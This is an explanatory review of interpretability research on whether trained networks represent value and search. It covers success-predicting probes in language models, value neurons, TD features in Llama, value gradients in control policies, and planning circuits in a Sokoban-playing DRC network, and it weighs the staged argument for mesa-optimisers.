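Choi and colleagues wanted a replacement for the full-size critic in language-model training that needed less compute. Their probe takes as input the policy's hidden states at the end of the question and at the end of the reasoning, and three measures of the policy's uncertainty about each next token. For comparison, they trained a full-size critic on the same 4,096 examples. They measured how well the probe's and the critic's predictions each correlated with the policy's success rate over eight answers to new questions.

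| Task | Qwen3-4B, critic | Qwen3-4B, probe | GPT-OSS-120B, critic | GPT-OSS-120B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (DAPO-Math) | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.495 | 0.661 |
| Maths (DeepScaleR) | 0.384 | 0.609 | 0.531 | 0.806 |
| Coding | 0.056 | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.623 |
| Tool use | 0.440 | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.836 |
| Instruction following | 0.150 | 0.642 | 0.341 | 0.671 |

Across four models and five datasets, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 cases and the smaller average error in 16. But the critic received only the question, while the probe also had access to the reasoning. The small number of examples also handicaps a critic with billions of weights. In a separate test on maths, a probe given only the hidden states from the question had a correlation of 0.569, below the critic's 0.676 on similar data. The probe's lead therefore seems to come mostly from its access to the reasoning.

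Much of what the probe uses is also available without looking inside the network. On the same maths test, token uncertainty alone gave a correlation of 0.780 and answer length alone gave 0.494. The full probe's correlation rose only from 0.807 with hidden states from the first layer to 0.834 with those from layer 19, the best layer tested. A network has done very little of its computation after one layer, so the deeper layers added little to what the probe could get from the uncertainty measures and the last few words. These results show that expected reward is easy to decode, but they are poor evidence of a separate evaluator deep in the network.

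The probe still works well as a critic. A baseline must not depend on the answer it is used to judge, so Choi and colleagues have the policy write two answers to each question and use the hidden states from each to set the baseline for the other. In maths training, this raised average accuracy on seven competitions from 25.8% to 50.1%. Accuracy reached 40.7% when each answer supplied its own baseline. PPO with a full-size critic reached 49.3%, so the probe was at least as useful and took much less compute.

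### Removing the neurons a probe relies on

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs the information that their probe uses. They measured how well the probe predicts success from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Then they removed the probe's inputs with the smallest weights and measured again. Accuracy hardly fell, even with less than 1% of the inputs left. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, where a neuron is one number in the hidden state.

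The predictions are only modestly accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than value neurons on both benchmarks. The value neuron figures use the best pruning level in each case, which probably inflates them slightly.

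It is not very surprising that a few neurons are enough, because the chance of success is a single number. Xu and colleagues got a more striking result by setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero. The model they used has 7 billion parameters and normally solves 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. They compared the result with removing the same number of random neurons, and with removing neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that favours large weights and activations.

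| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Wanda neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

The model needs these neurons, but it may need them for something other than value. Transformers often have a few neurons with very large activations, and zeroing them can break the network regardless of what information they carry. Xu and colleagues say their value neurons overlap with such neurons, and they have not ruled out this overlap as a cause of the damage. Because the probe reads raw activations, the size of a neuron's activations may also influence whether the probe selects it. Xu and colleagues also caution that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons.

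Xu and colleagues also ran controls in layer 2, zeroing neurons chosen by four methods for finding unusually influential activations or weights. Accuracy stayed between 65.8% and 76.0%, compared with 37.0% when they zeroed value neurons. This makes large activations a less likely explanation in that layer. But removing value neurons did the least damage in layer 2, and the controls did not cover layer 5, where removing them cut accuracy almost to zero. Xu and colleagues still describe the experiments as preliminary. They say an independent replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results, but do not report what it found.

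Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on two other reasoning benchmarks, by 40 and 16 percentage points, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward. The difference may instead reflect answer length, since factual answers are short and a small disturbance can build up over a long solution.

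The neurons don't seem to be a product of reinforcement learning. About 44% of the top 1% in the trained model were also in the top 1% of its base model, compared with 1% expected by chance. This fits the idea that a model can learn to predict success from ordinary text, though neurons with large activations would probably overlap between the two models too.

### Temporal-difference signals in Llama

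In the experiments described so far, the value is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied values that a model has to work out from rewards in its prompt. Llama 3 70B played a simple game in which it chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose left or right again to receive a reward. It played 30 rounds, the first seven with random moves, and the prompt recorded everything that had happened.

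Llama often learned the best choices, whereas the 8-billion-parameter version played roughly at chance. The first move never earned a reward, so a player had to account for later rewards to choose it well. A Q-learning model described Llama's choices better than a model that used only the immediate reward, and much better than one that just repeated earlier choices.

Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each of Llama's hidden states from a small number of active features. The feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34 and had a correlation of 0.58 with it, so the TD error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned less reward and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the layer's least correlated feature did not make its choices look less like Q-learning. Forcing the TD feature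 to a negative value weakened the signals for action values and TD errors in later layers.

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid. Removing four features that each correlated at 0.75 or higher with the TD error made its predictions much worse, while removing four unrelated features had little effect. This is better evidence that Llama uses the features than a decline in general reasoning would be, because the researchers knew what the model should be computing and the damage was consistent with losing that computation.

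The controls could have been stronger, though. A feature with almost no correlation may be inactive during the task, so removing it would do little anyway. A harder test would compare features that are equally active but track something else. Demircan and colleagues also found TD-like signals when Llama predicted the next step of a random walk through a network of words, a task with no rewards. The features may therefore belong to a general system for learning from surprises in the prompt, which also handles rewards.

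### Value gradients in control policies

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, studied policies that control a physical system and keep a memory from one moment to the next. Here V is the expected future cost, so lower is better. If the cost of an action u is ½Ru², and the action changes the state x at a rate of g·u, the best action minimises

½Ru² + g·u·∂V/∂x

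which gives u = −(g/R) ∂V/∂x. The action depends on the slope of V and not on its level, just as V cancels when an entropy-regularised policy compares two actions. If a control policy carries value information in its memory, the slope is therefore the thing to look for.

Leeftink and colleagues trained policies to bring a simplified model of a nerve cell to rest while observing only part of its state. They computed the true slopes numerically for 500 optimal runs, then tested how well a linear probe could recover them from each policy's memory. A linear probe given the system's true state already explained 87% of the variation in the slopes, so a memory that only tracked the state perfectly would appear to contain value information. They therefore recalculated this baseline for the states each policy visited. The table shows how much more or less of the variation the memory explained than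 this baseline.

| Memory design | Trained on reward alone | Also trained on value slopes |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.140 | +0.066 |
| GRU | +0.003 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | +0.024 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | +0.003 | +0.060 |
| LRU | +0.008 | +0.033 |
| S6 | +0.049 | +0.060 |

With reward alone, only S6 was clearly above the baseline. Without that baseline, the probes would have looked like strong evidence of an internal evaluator, because they explained 73% to 91% of the variation in the slopes. No short list of numbers fully describes a maths problem, so there is no equally good baseline for language models, and the positive results there have passed a much easier test.

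When Leeftink and colleagues also trained each memory to match the slope of the critic's predictions, five of the six designs rose clearly above the baseline. This extra training also improved the average returns of all three designs they tested on two simulated humanoid robots. So the missing information was useful and the memories could hold it, but they had mostly not learned it from training on reward.

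This doesn't mean that the policies had no information about value. In the nerve-cell task, the action was a fixed linear function of the memory, and the best action is a fixed linear function of one part of the slope, so an optimal policy's memory must contain that part. The trained policies may have fallen short of optimal, or their memories may have lacked only the part of the slope that doesn't affect the action. Either way, a policy can learn to act reasonably well without a full description of how value changes around it. The experiment covers only one small system, and a linear probe would miss information stored in a more complicated form.

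### Is a predictor of success an evaluator of options?

A probe can predict success very well and still be useless for choosing between approaches. Suppose a model faces an easy question, for which two possible approaches succeed 95% and 85% of the time, and a hard one, for which two approaches succeed 15% and 5% of the time. A predictor that returns 0.9 for both approaches to the easy question and 0.1 for both approaches to the hard one has a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, but it can't tell which approach is better for either question. The language-model critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested had this weakness. Choi and colleagues' probe predicts the value of whole questions, as do most of Xu and colleagues' tests of value neurons, so their results leave open whether the hidden states can rank options.

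Xu and colleagues ran one test that used a probe to choose between options. They trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changes the chance of success. The model then wrote four candidates for each new paragraph, and an external program kept the one that the probe rated highest. On MATH500, average accuracy across three models was 72.3% with this method and 66.1% with a random choice. The hidden states therefore contain some information that helps to rank options. But the method is the textual equivalent of one-ply greedy play, and the result doesn't show that the model makes such comparisons when it writes on its own.

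In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) tested more directly what a model does with its prediction. They wrote 300 conversations in which a player has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". In a paragraph where the player had just worked out the rule, they subtracted the average hidden state before the rule was satisfied from the average after it. This gave them a value direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, and they could then push the hidden states along it while the model worked on other tasks.

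Pushing the model towards high value made it more likely to write that its unfinished solution to a maths problem would succeed. It also wrote fewer phrases such as "Wait" that signal a change of course. Pushing it towards low value had the opposite effects. The model therefore seems to use this value information, which affects at least how confidently it continues.

When Jiang and colleagues asked the model to pick one item from a list that included words such as "dolphin" and "broccoli", pushing an item's hidden states towards high value along the value direction did not make the model pick that item more often. Pushing them along a different direction, which separates text written after the first positive feedback from text written before it, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this second direction represents how good something is, while the value direction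 represents the model's confidence in what it is doing. The increase is small, and the test covered only ten words in one model.

They found a similar split after training models to prefer a particular word. The models picked it 88% of the time, up from 27% before training. In a sample of ten models, the value direction ranked the preferred word highest in the list of options 20.2% of the time, hardly more than the 19.3% before training. Where the word appeared in the model's own answer, training raised the figure from 24.1% to 35.9%. The models learned a strong preference with almost no change in the value direction where the options appeared, so the confidence seems to follow the choice more than cause it.

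A predictor of success can still help a model decide whether to continue its current approach or start over, without comparing a list of options. If the model expects its current approach to succeed 30% of the time and a fresh start to succeed 50% of the time, it should start over. When the value of a fresh start is roughly constant, the model needs to track only its prediction for the current approach, which serves as the action value of continuing, and switch when that prediction falls too low. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this description, but they measured how often the model changed course, not whether it did so at the right moments.

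## Whether training rewards an evaluator before any search exists

Language models can predict their own success fairly well, but there is little sign that they use these predictions to compare options. The predictions would matter more if further training could produce a search that uses them.

### The argument in stages

The case that a network could acquire a search gradually has four steps:

1. Gradient training favours parts that lower the loss now, not parts that will only be useful later.
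2. A search needs a transition model, an evaluator and a selection rule.
3. An evaluator improves choices without any deeper search, as one-ply play shows in backgammon and chess.
4. Training can therefore build the evaluator first and add the other parts later, because each addition improves a system that already works.

A toy model shows how much depends on step 3. Let e, t and s be the strengths of the evaluator, the transition model and the selection rule, each between 0 and 1. If performance equals e × t × s, it rises with e at a rate of t × s, which is 0.0001 when t and s are both 0.01. If the evaluator is also useful by itself, so that performance is 0.3e + e × t × s, the rate is 0.3001 at the same values of t and s. Once e has grown from 0.01 to 1, strengthening either of the other parts improves performance 100 times as much as before.

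Under the same model, the three parts may not need to develop in stages. Training adjusts all the weights at once, and a new network's random weights may contain faint versions of all three. Assume that performance equals the product of the parts' strengths, and that each part grows at a rate equal to the performance gained per unit increase in its strength. Parts that start at 0.1 then reach full strength, 1, after 9 units of time, and parts that start at 0.01 need 99. All three would appear together after a long plateau.

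Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known account of learned search in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A network that becomes an optimiser through training is a mesa-optimiser. They expect training to favour mesa-optimisers when a task is so varied that a compact search works better than a large collection of specific responses. But they add that nearly all training is a local search, so it can reach a mesa-optimiser only through a series of small improvements. The staged argument describes one such series.

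In *Selection vs Control*, a post from the same year, Abram Demski distinguishes systems that can try out and score many candidates from controllers, which have to steer towards a goal as they act. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without comparing plans. The distinction suggests that a better evaluator could make a controller more effective without bringing it any closer to search, so steps 1 to 3 could all be true of a network that never develops search.

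Alex Turner and Quintin Pope doubt that learning produces a single evaluator. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a post from 2022, they propose that reinforcement builds up many separate influences on decisions, each active in the kinds of situation that formed it. Turner expects something similar in trained networks. If they are right, a network may have strong preferences in every familiar situation but lack the component a search needs, one that can score any imagined situation.

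### Does an evaluator help by itself?

A value head has its own term in the loss. Language models trained by imitation or with GRPO have no such term, so training favours an evaluator only if it improves the text they write. Probe results for networks without a value loss are mixed. The value neurons in one language model overlapped heavily with those in its base model, which was trained without a value loss. But most of the control policies that Leeftink and colleagues trained on reward alone had learned little about value slopes beyond what could be inferred from the state.

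When the actor and critic share layers, step 4 can start from features that the network learned to reduce the value loss. This is true whether or not evaluation would have improved the actions without that loss.

One-ply play supports step 3 less than it first appears to, because it already uses the simplest form of all three parts of a search, and the programmer supplies two of them.

Action values avoid much of this difficulty, since DeepMind's action-value chess player played well without receiving the next positions. The output layer of an ordinary policy also turns scores into probabilities, so selecting an action only requires sampling from them or taking the most probable one. A network that computes action values can therefore use them before any search exists.

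To search, a network that can score actual options must also learn to score imagined ones. A network that runs each layer once evaluates the current position in particular layers. To evaluate an imagined position that it works out in a later layer, it would need a second copy of the evaluator's weights further on. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can reuse its evaluator. Learning an evaluator first and search later should therefore be easier for recurrent networks.

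A policy might also rank actions without having a separable evaluator. In the ideal entropy-regularised policy, for example, the state value cancels out when actions are compared. But a search that has followed two lines to different positions must compare those positions, and the differences between moves within each position are not enough to do that.

There is a way around this in principle. In a single-player game with no chance, no discount and a reward only at the end, the advantage of an action is V(s′) − V(s). Adding the advantages along a line cancels every intermediate value:

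A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = V(end) − V(start)

If one line has advantages of 0 and −0.1 and another has 0 and 0, the second ends in a position worth 0.1 more. A policy with accurate relative preferences could therefore compare distant positions without representing V, but small errors would add up along the line. In the one related test in language models, Xu and colleagues chose passages by how much more probable training had made them, and accuracy fell slightly below that of a random choice.

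### A Sokoban player trained without a planner

These objections are hard to settle in the abstract, so a concrete example helps. Researchers have analyzed in detail the planning learned by a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the design, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It keeps a grid of numbers that matches the layout of the board and updates each square from its neighbours. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before every move. Guez and colleagues trained it with ordinary actor-critic learning, without search or an explicit transition model. The critic served as a baseline for the policy's updates.

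| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (no recurrence) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (uses a learned transition model) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a spatial grid | 5% | 74% |

The DRC also improved with extra computation before acting. It solved about 5% more of the harder levels when Guez and colleagues made the trained networks stand still for a few steps at the start. The recurrent network without a grid did not improve, so recurrence alone was not enough to produce the gain, and the spatial layout seems to have mattered a great deal.

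Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, such as benefiting from extra computation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the agent's internal processing. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The researchers fitted probes to each square of the DRC's grid to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

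The routes affect behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the activations to discourage the short route and encourage the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way 98.8% of the time and pushed a box the long way 80.6% of the time. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

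The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is more qualitative. In several levels, the decoded plan first sends two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them. In others, it drops a route through a corridor that the agent could not have used. A more systematic test uses levels in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that the agent still has to enter. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps when it was 14 squares long, apparently because it has to extend its plan backward from the far end of the corridor before the plan can conflict with that first push.

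### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, worked out how the weights produce such plans. Their DRC has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and they labelled 59 of them path channels. A high number in a box-right channel, for instance, means a box on that square will go right. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover up to about 50. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the second push until the first is over.

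The first layers start a plan where they detect a box, a target or the agent. They activate a few squares ahead of a box in each direction and a few squares leading back from a target. The network then extends both ends with its kernels, the small grids of weights that connect each square to its neighbours. One type of kernel copies activation in a box-right channel to the next square on the right, and a matching one extends it backwards. Other kernels start a turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when something blocks it.

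These kernels act as a transition model because they encode where a box will be after each push. However, they describe only local changes. The network handles each box separately and never represents the whole next board, and each layer holds its own version of the plan.

Activation fades as a route grows. If each step passed on 90% of the activation, 35% would remain after 10 squares and 4% after 30. This fits the network's results on a zigzag pattern, which it solved easily in smaller grids but failed to solve in grids larger than 15 × 15. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25.

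To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, they replaced the channels' stored contents with what the network would compute from the previous observation alone. This removed the accumulated history but kept the short-term computation. On medium-difficulty levels, it reduced the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37. Because the path group is larger, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the rate by 41.3%. These results are good evidence about where the network keeps its plan, but they do not show whether the stored numbers represent how good the plan is.

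### How the network drops bad branches

Walls create strong negative activations in some path channels. The kernels spread negative activation just as they spread positive activation, so a route that hits a wall weakens from the wall backwards. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing back from the target continued straight up through a junction, hit a wall, turned right and hit another. The negative activation then spread back towards the junction, and another branch grew from there and connected with the box.

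Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative number at the second wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at moments when a stretch of the plan was about to collapse next to a negative square. The change prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because those channels also help choose between routes, so their numbers can be negative for other reasons.

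That choice relies on a winner-takes-all mechanism. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a small lead grows quickly. For example, if two directions start with activations of 0.6 and 0.5, and each step subtracts half of the other's activation from each, they fall to 0.35 and 0.20 after one step and 0.25 and 0.025 after two. The stronger direction is then ten times as strong as the other, up from 1.2 times. In the network, each direction also reinforces itself, which keeps the stronger activation from fading. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the connections between the competing channels left both routes active.

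### Is activation strength a value?

The network grows routes, weakens the ones that fail and keeps the strongest. In the first version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path activations as analogous to a value function, since they carry positive and negative information along a route and determine which route the network keeps. A later version compares them with action values, Q(s,a), and lists differences. Each activation belongs to a square and a direction, much as an action value belongs to a state and an action. However, an action value predicts an outcome, and there are good reasons to doubt that activation strength does.

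Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly built routes from the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so the longer route would lose it at least 0.6 points more. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one still two, the network chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, without any number that represents the points lost on each route.

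The network also has a real state-value estimate, the output of its critic. A solved level earns 1 point for each of four boxes and 10 for finishing, so with n steps left at the start, the return before discounting is

14 − 0.1n

A critic can therefore predict the return well if it knows how long the plan is. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in an earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), that a linear probe on activations averaged over the board could recover 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation in the critic's output. They suspect that both the probe and the critic count the squares in the plan. If so, the critic's estimate depends on a plan that already exists, whereas in the staged argument the evaluator comes first.

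In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for separate values of competing plans. Probes on individual squares recovered only 41.0% to 79.2% of the variation in the critic's output, and the team saw no sign that these probes captured the values of different plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest value.

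The later work found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them, but it does not fully overturn that conclusion. The routes compete square by square, and a route's strength can keep changing as activation spreads along it. The probes were trained to predict the critic's output, so they could easily have missed such a local signal. The network seems to do part of what an evaluator does without containing an evaluator that one could remove and apply to an arbitrary position.

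This matters for the claim, in the first version of the 2025 paper, that the DRC is a mesa-optimiser. The DRC does construct and compare partial plans internally, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Path strength may not qualify, because it doesn't measure the reward and is hard to separate from the plan itself.

The network also sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although each step lowers its score. At the start of these cycles, the probes' predictions of box movements scored 51% on a measure that balances false predictions against missed ones, compared with 68% at matching times in other levels. The plan then improved faster than usual. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. Because one bad push can make a level unsolvable, training could reward a signal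 that the plan isn't ready, even if the network had no other plan to compare it with.

The DRC may not have such a signal, because a probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly. The agent might circle simply because no route has yet produced a strong preference for a particular push.

### Which part came first?

Structures in a finished network give little evidence of the order in which they developed, so the staged argument needs evidence from training. Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra thinking time only after training.

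Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they measured how well new probes could decode the plan, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved with five extra thinking steps. The two measures rose together early in training, and the agent benefited reliably from extra thinking steps only once the plan was fairly easy to decode. This suggests that plan representations and the process that refines them developed at about the same time.

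The result does not show when the evaluator emerged in training, because neither measure isolates it. The plan measure is also hard to interpret early in training, because the probes predict the agent's own future moves, and an agent that behaves almost randomly has no consistent moves to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular. The examples of the agent revising bad plans all come from the fully trained network.

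In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues report that most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion steps. They did not track their value probes during training. The later version of the 2025 paper does follow one mechanism, the winner-takes-all connections. It compares the average weight from each direction's short-term channels to themselves (self) with the average weight to the other directions' channels (cross):

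(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The result is +1 when directions reinforce themselves and suppress competing directions. It stayed near −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 at about 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training.

The change may have been more gradual than it looks, because the formula gives +1 whenever the first weight is positive and the second negative, whatever their size. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 score the same as the roughly 0.5 and −0.2 that the network eventually reached. The self-connections also include the kernels that extend a route in a straight line, so the measure doesn't cleanly separate choosing a route from building one. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the two kinds of kernel emerged in distinct phases, but they give dates only for the winner-takes-all pattern.

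Guez and colleagues' network already solved 80% of ordinary levels after 20 million steps. If the later network learned at a similar rate, it became a competent player at about the time the winner-takes-all pattern formed. That timing would be consistent with several parts developing together, as in the toy model where only the product counts, or with a sequence too quick for these measurements to resolve. None of the four papers shows whether evaluation, route extension or selection came first. The order is similarly unclear in AlphaZero's checkpoints, because its chess concepts and its choice of opening moves changed over the same period.

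Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more training runs, and winner-takes-all connections in most of them, so the solution does not depend on a particular set of starting weights. It may depend on the network's design. A push has the same effect everywhere on the board, and a convolutional network applies the same kernel to every square, so it can learn a rough transition model unusually easily. In a chess network or a language model, predicting the next situation could be much harder than evaluating it, and the parts might develop in a different order. Probes could also decode a long-term plan from the ResNet, and the plan improved from the early layers to the middle ones, but the comparison is only partial because nobody has traced the weights that build the plan.

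All the Sokoban networks that these researchers examined for plans had a critic with its own loss, so the results can't show whether training on behaviour alone would have produced the same structures. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC networks purely to imitate an expert, but reported only how accurately the networks predicted the expert's moves. Looking for path channels and pruning in such a network would directly test whether they develop without a value loss. To find out whether route extension, pruning or selection came first, researchers would also need to disable each one separately at many points in training and measure its contribution at each point.
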